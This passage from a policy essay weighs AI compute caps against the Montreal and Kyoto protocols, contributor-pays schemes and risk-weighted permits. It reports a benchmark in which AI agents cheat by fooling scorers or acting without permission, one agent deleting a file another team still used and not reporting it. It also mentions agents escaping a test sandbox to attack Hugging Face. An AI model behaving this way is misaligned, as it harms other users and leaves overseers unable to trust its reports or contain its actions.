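Two environmental treaties help test the objection. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it came into force in 2005. It set emission limits only for industrialised countries, in line with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. China ratified it without having to cut its emissions. The US Senate had already voted 95–0, in July 1997, against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

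The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. China and India joined only after that. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that 183 countries had ratified the protocol and that global emissions of these chemicals had fallen by over 95%. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

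The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both made rich countries do more, at least at first. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) describes Montreal's separate targets and timetables as a model for Kyoto. So states sometimes accept treaties that require more of the main contributors. The United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol even though it had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s.

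Sunstein attributes the difference to American self-interest. Ozone loss threatened Americans' health so badly that the United States would have gained by phasing out the chemicals even if no other country had, and American companies led the search for substitutes. Prominent analyses of Kyoto predicted that the United States would pay a lot and gain little, and some of the most influential ones found that it would lose overall even if every country complied. Sunstein doesn't endorse those figures, but thinks American officials acted on them.

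Magraw (2008) replies that cost-benefit analysis can't be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause it. A problem caused by energy and farming requires many more people to change what they do than one caused by a few chemicals. This explains well why Kyoto was harder, but it fits with Sunstein's account, because having more to change is one reason the expected costs were so high.

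The treaties also differed in how they treated poorer countries. Montreal gave those countries later deadlines but still required them to phase out the chemicals. Kyoto set them no limits, so American senators could complain that their country would pay while a competitor did nothing. Montreal also made it costly to stay out by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join.

A compute cap has some of Montreal's advantages. A few companies make AI chips, just as a few made CFCs, and members could refuse to sell to outsiders. A cap could also be worth far more to the United States than it would lose from any plausible cut in its compute. If the cap reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent 3.4 million expected American deaths. At $10 million a life, a little below the values American agencies use, that would be worth $34 trillion.

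In other respects a cap is more like Kyoto. Americans could replace the CFCs in their refrigerators, but compute has no substitute. And although the United States would have gained from phasing out CFCs alone, limiting its own AI would do much less for its safety if China did not do the same. Both governments now treat AI mainly as a race, so a cap would probably fail as Kyoto did. It would look more like Montreal if both came to believe that the danger was serious, and they are unlikely to negotiate a cap until they do. Even then, each might want the other to bear the greater burden.

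The Montreal Protocol's terms suggest a way to charge contributors without losing their consent. All countries would eventually accept the same rules, but those with few chips would have longer to comply, and the leading states would pay into a fund. The contributors would then give up mostly money. The American delegation could tell Congress that China had accepted every restriction the United States had, a claim that supporters of the Kyoto Protocol could not make.

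### Consent from everyone else

A cap may also need the consent of countries that did little to create the danger. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. Developers could train dangerous models in data centres there. Local programmers could adapt models with public weights, and many of the people who rate models' answers during training may live in these countries.

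Abungu and colleagues also note that such countries have helped write international rules. These countries argued in climate negotiations that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and in patent disputes that public health mattered more than protecting intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They would then have strong reason to oppose a cap that preserved existing holdings, since it would fix their shares near zero just as compute became more valuable.

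Contributor-pays reasoning could therefore win over some countries even as it drives others away. India's government would find it easier to defend inspections at home if the leading AI states were paying for them. But the countries with the best claim to help often have little bargaining power. Malaysia can threaten to become a refuge for unmonitored training because it has large data centres. Malawi has hardly any chips, and the United States and China could stop selling it more. If the terms depended on bargaining alone, Malaysia might do well and Malawi would get almost nothing, although both face the same danger.

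### Would less careful developers get the compute?

If the largest contributors were also the most careful companies, cutting their shares would move compute to more reckless ones, and the cap might increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides some evidence on how developers differ. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by fooling the scoring system or acting without permission. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

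Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Four models with public weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more compute than any other American developer, and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, was using the least of the leading five. In this case, a contributor-pays rule would move compute from OpenAI, whose model cheated least, to SpaceXAI, whose model cheated in about half of its runs.

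Adjusting for contribution wouldn't move much compute among the five companies. If they started with the shares of compute they were using in late 2025, and governments set λ at one half, OpenAI's share of the total would fall from 28.4% to 27.4% and SpaceXAI's would rise from 10.1% to 10.8%. The effect is small because all five are large contributors. A rule that moved compute from all of them to newcomers would be more worrying, especially if nobody had tested the newcomers' models.

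The results are also weak evidence of how safe a company is overall. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so two models from the same company can differ more than the companies do. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The estimates are rough because there were so few scenarios, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack an agent.

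The tests also don't cover how well a company guards its models' weights or what it does with models it hasn't released. In July 2026, five months before OpenAI topped this ranking, some of its agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

There is still some reason to take cheating seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its title, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A model that cheats in half of its runs probably needs fixing before anyone relies on it. But its developer might fix it in the next release, whereas a treaty might set shares for years. It would be better to make every company meet the same safety conditions before it can use its share, whatever its size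 or history.

### Deterring the next race

A charge for past contributions gives companies a reason to hide them. Chips would be hard to hide, because suppliers and cloud companies keep their own sales records. A company could more easily conceal an important training method or an unreleased model. If governments counted published methods, researchers would stop publishing, and others would lose the chance to find the dangers in their work. Governments could have inspectors in place before announcing any charge, and could charge more for contributions that a company had concealed.

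Nobody appears to have worked out how the timing of such a rule would affect AI developers, but the basic point is familiar from taxes. A charge announced today can't change what a company did before 2026, but if it applies to dangerous training from next year, it might lead the company to train less. If deterrence were the only aim, governments should charge only for future conduct. But Viktor has a reason to pay for the blast-proof store because he created the need for it, even if the bill can't deter him from anything.

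If governments retroactively charged AI companies for dangers the companies knew about before any rule existed, the founders of the next risky industry might be more careful. They might also invest elsewhere because they expect governments to change the rules whenever they like. A charge limited to what developers did after their leaders had publicly warned of extinction would be less likely to frighten people who run ordinary businesses.

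Announcing a baseline date in advance could make the race worse. Suppose governments said in 2027 that each company's baseline would be the compute it held at the end of 2028. Every company would buy as many chips as it could before then, and the contributor-pays adjustment wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If SpaceXAI doubled its compute while the other four companies kept theirs constant, its final share would rise from 10.8% to 18.6%, even with λ at one half, because the larger baseline would outweigh the larger deduction.

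Governments could avoid this by measuring each company's baseline at a date before they announced the cap, while counting contributions to the risk up to the day the cap began. Chips bought between those dates would then add nothing to a company's baseline, and using them for dangerous training would reduce its share.

### Permits weighted by risk

A rival approach is to charge developers for the danger they pose now and ignore what they did before. In February 2026 the economist Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed a version of cap-and-trade that would do this. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and those with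 stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

To use invented numbers, suppose a run normally requires 100 permits at $10 million each. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80, which cost $800 million, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150, which cost $1.5 billion. The careless developer would save money by improving its safeguards if the improvements cost less than $700 million and earned it the lower multiplier. The regulator would be limiting something closer to risk than to compute, because the total amount of compute would depend on who bought the permits. With 1,200 permits, careful developers could do 15 such runs, but careless ones could do only eight.

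Developers can reduce this charge by changing what they do, so it gives them a much better incentive than a deduction for the past. It also treats newcomers sensibly, because a reckless company founded last month would pay the higher rate. But it depends on how accurate the evaluations are. If they were as imprecise as Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5.5, hundreds of millions of dollars in charges could depend on luck, and developers would learn to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Christoph acknowledges other problems, such as companies splitting a large run into small ones to stay under the threshold and governments using the monitoring to spy on private firms. Christoph also warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far, because "compute is not harm".

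Like Friedman's scheme for sharing liability, risk-weighted permits would charge little to a company that started the race and then became careful. If it had also become rich, it could outbid everyone else. Revenue from auctioning the permits would help make up for this. Christoph suggests spending it on auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them. If high-stakes runs occupied 1.5 million H100-equivalents all year and permits cost an average of $1 per chip per hour, the auction would raise about $13 billion. That would cover the $10 billion assumed earlier for inspections and safety research, and leave about $3 billion for countries such as Malawi and Kenya.

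The auction revenue would come from whoever was training frontier models at the time, mostly the companies that created the danger. But the United States would have to let some of the money go abroad, so an auction would still need its consent. That consent may be easier to get, because American negotiators could describe the money as the price of a permit without having to admit that their country had done anything wrong.

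### What developers have offered

Some developers have begun to hold themselves back without a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presented the announcement as a follow-up to his September call for slower AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace.

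*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than a year. The pause may well hurt Anthropic, but everyone else gains much less from it, because competitors that close behind can keep training and soon reach whatever Anthropic has put off.

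One developer acting alone therefore can't give the world much more time, so a cap would have to bind several of them. The delay is also weak evidence that developers would consent to contributor-pays. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard for the next model. He didn't suggest that Anthropic owed anything for earlier models, and the company kept all its chips. No leading developer appears to have offered to take a smaller share than its competitors because of what it has already done.
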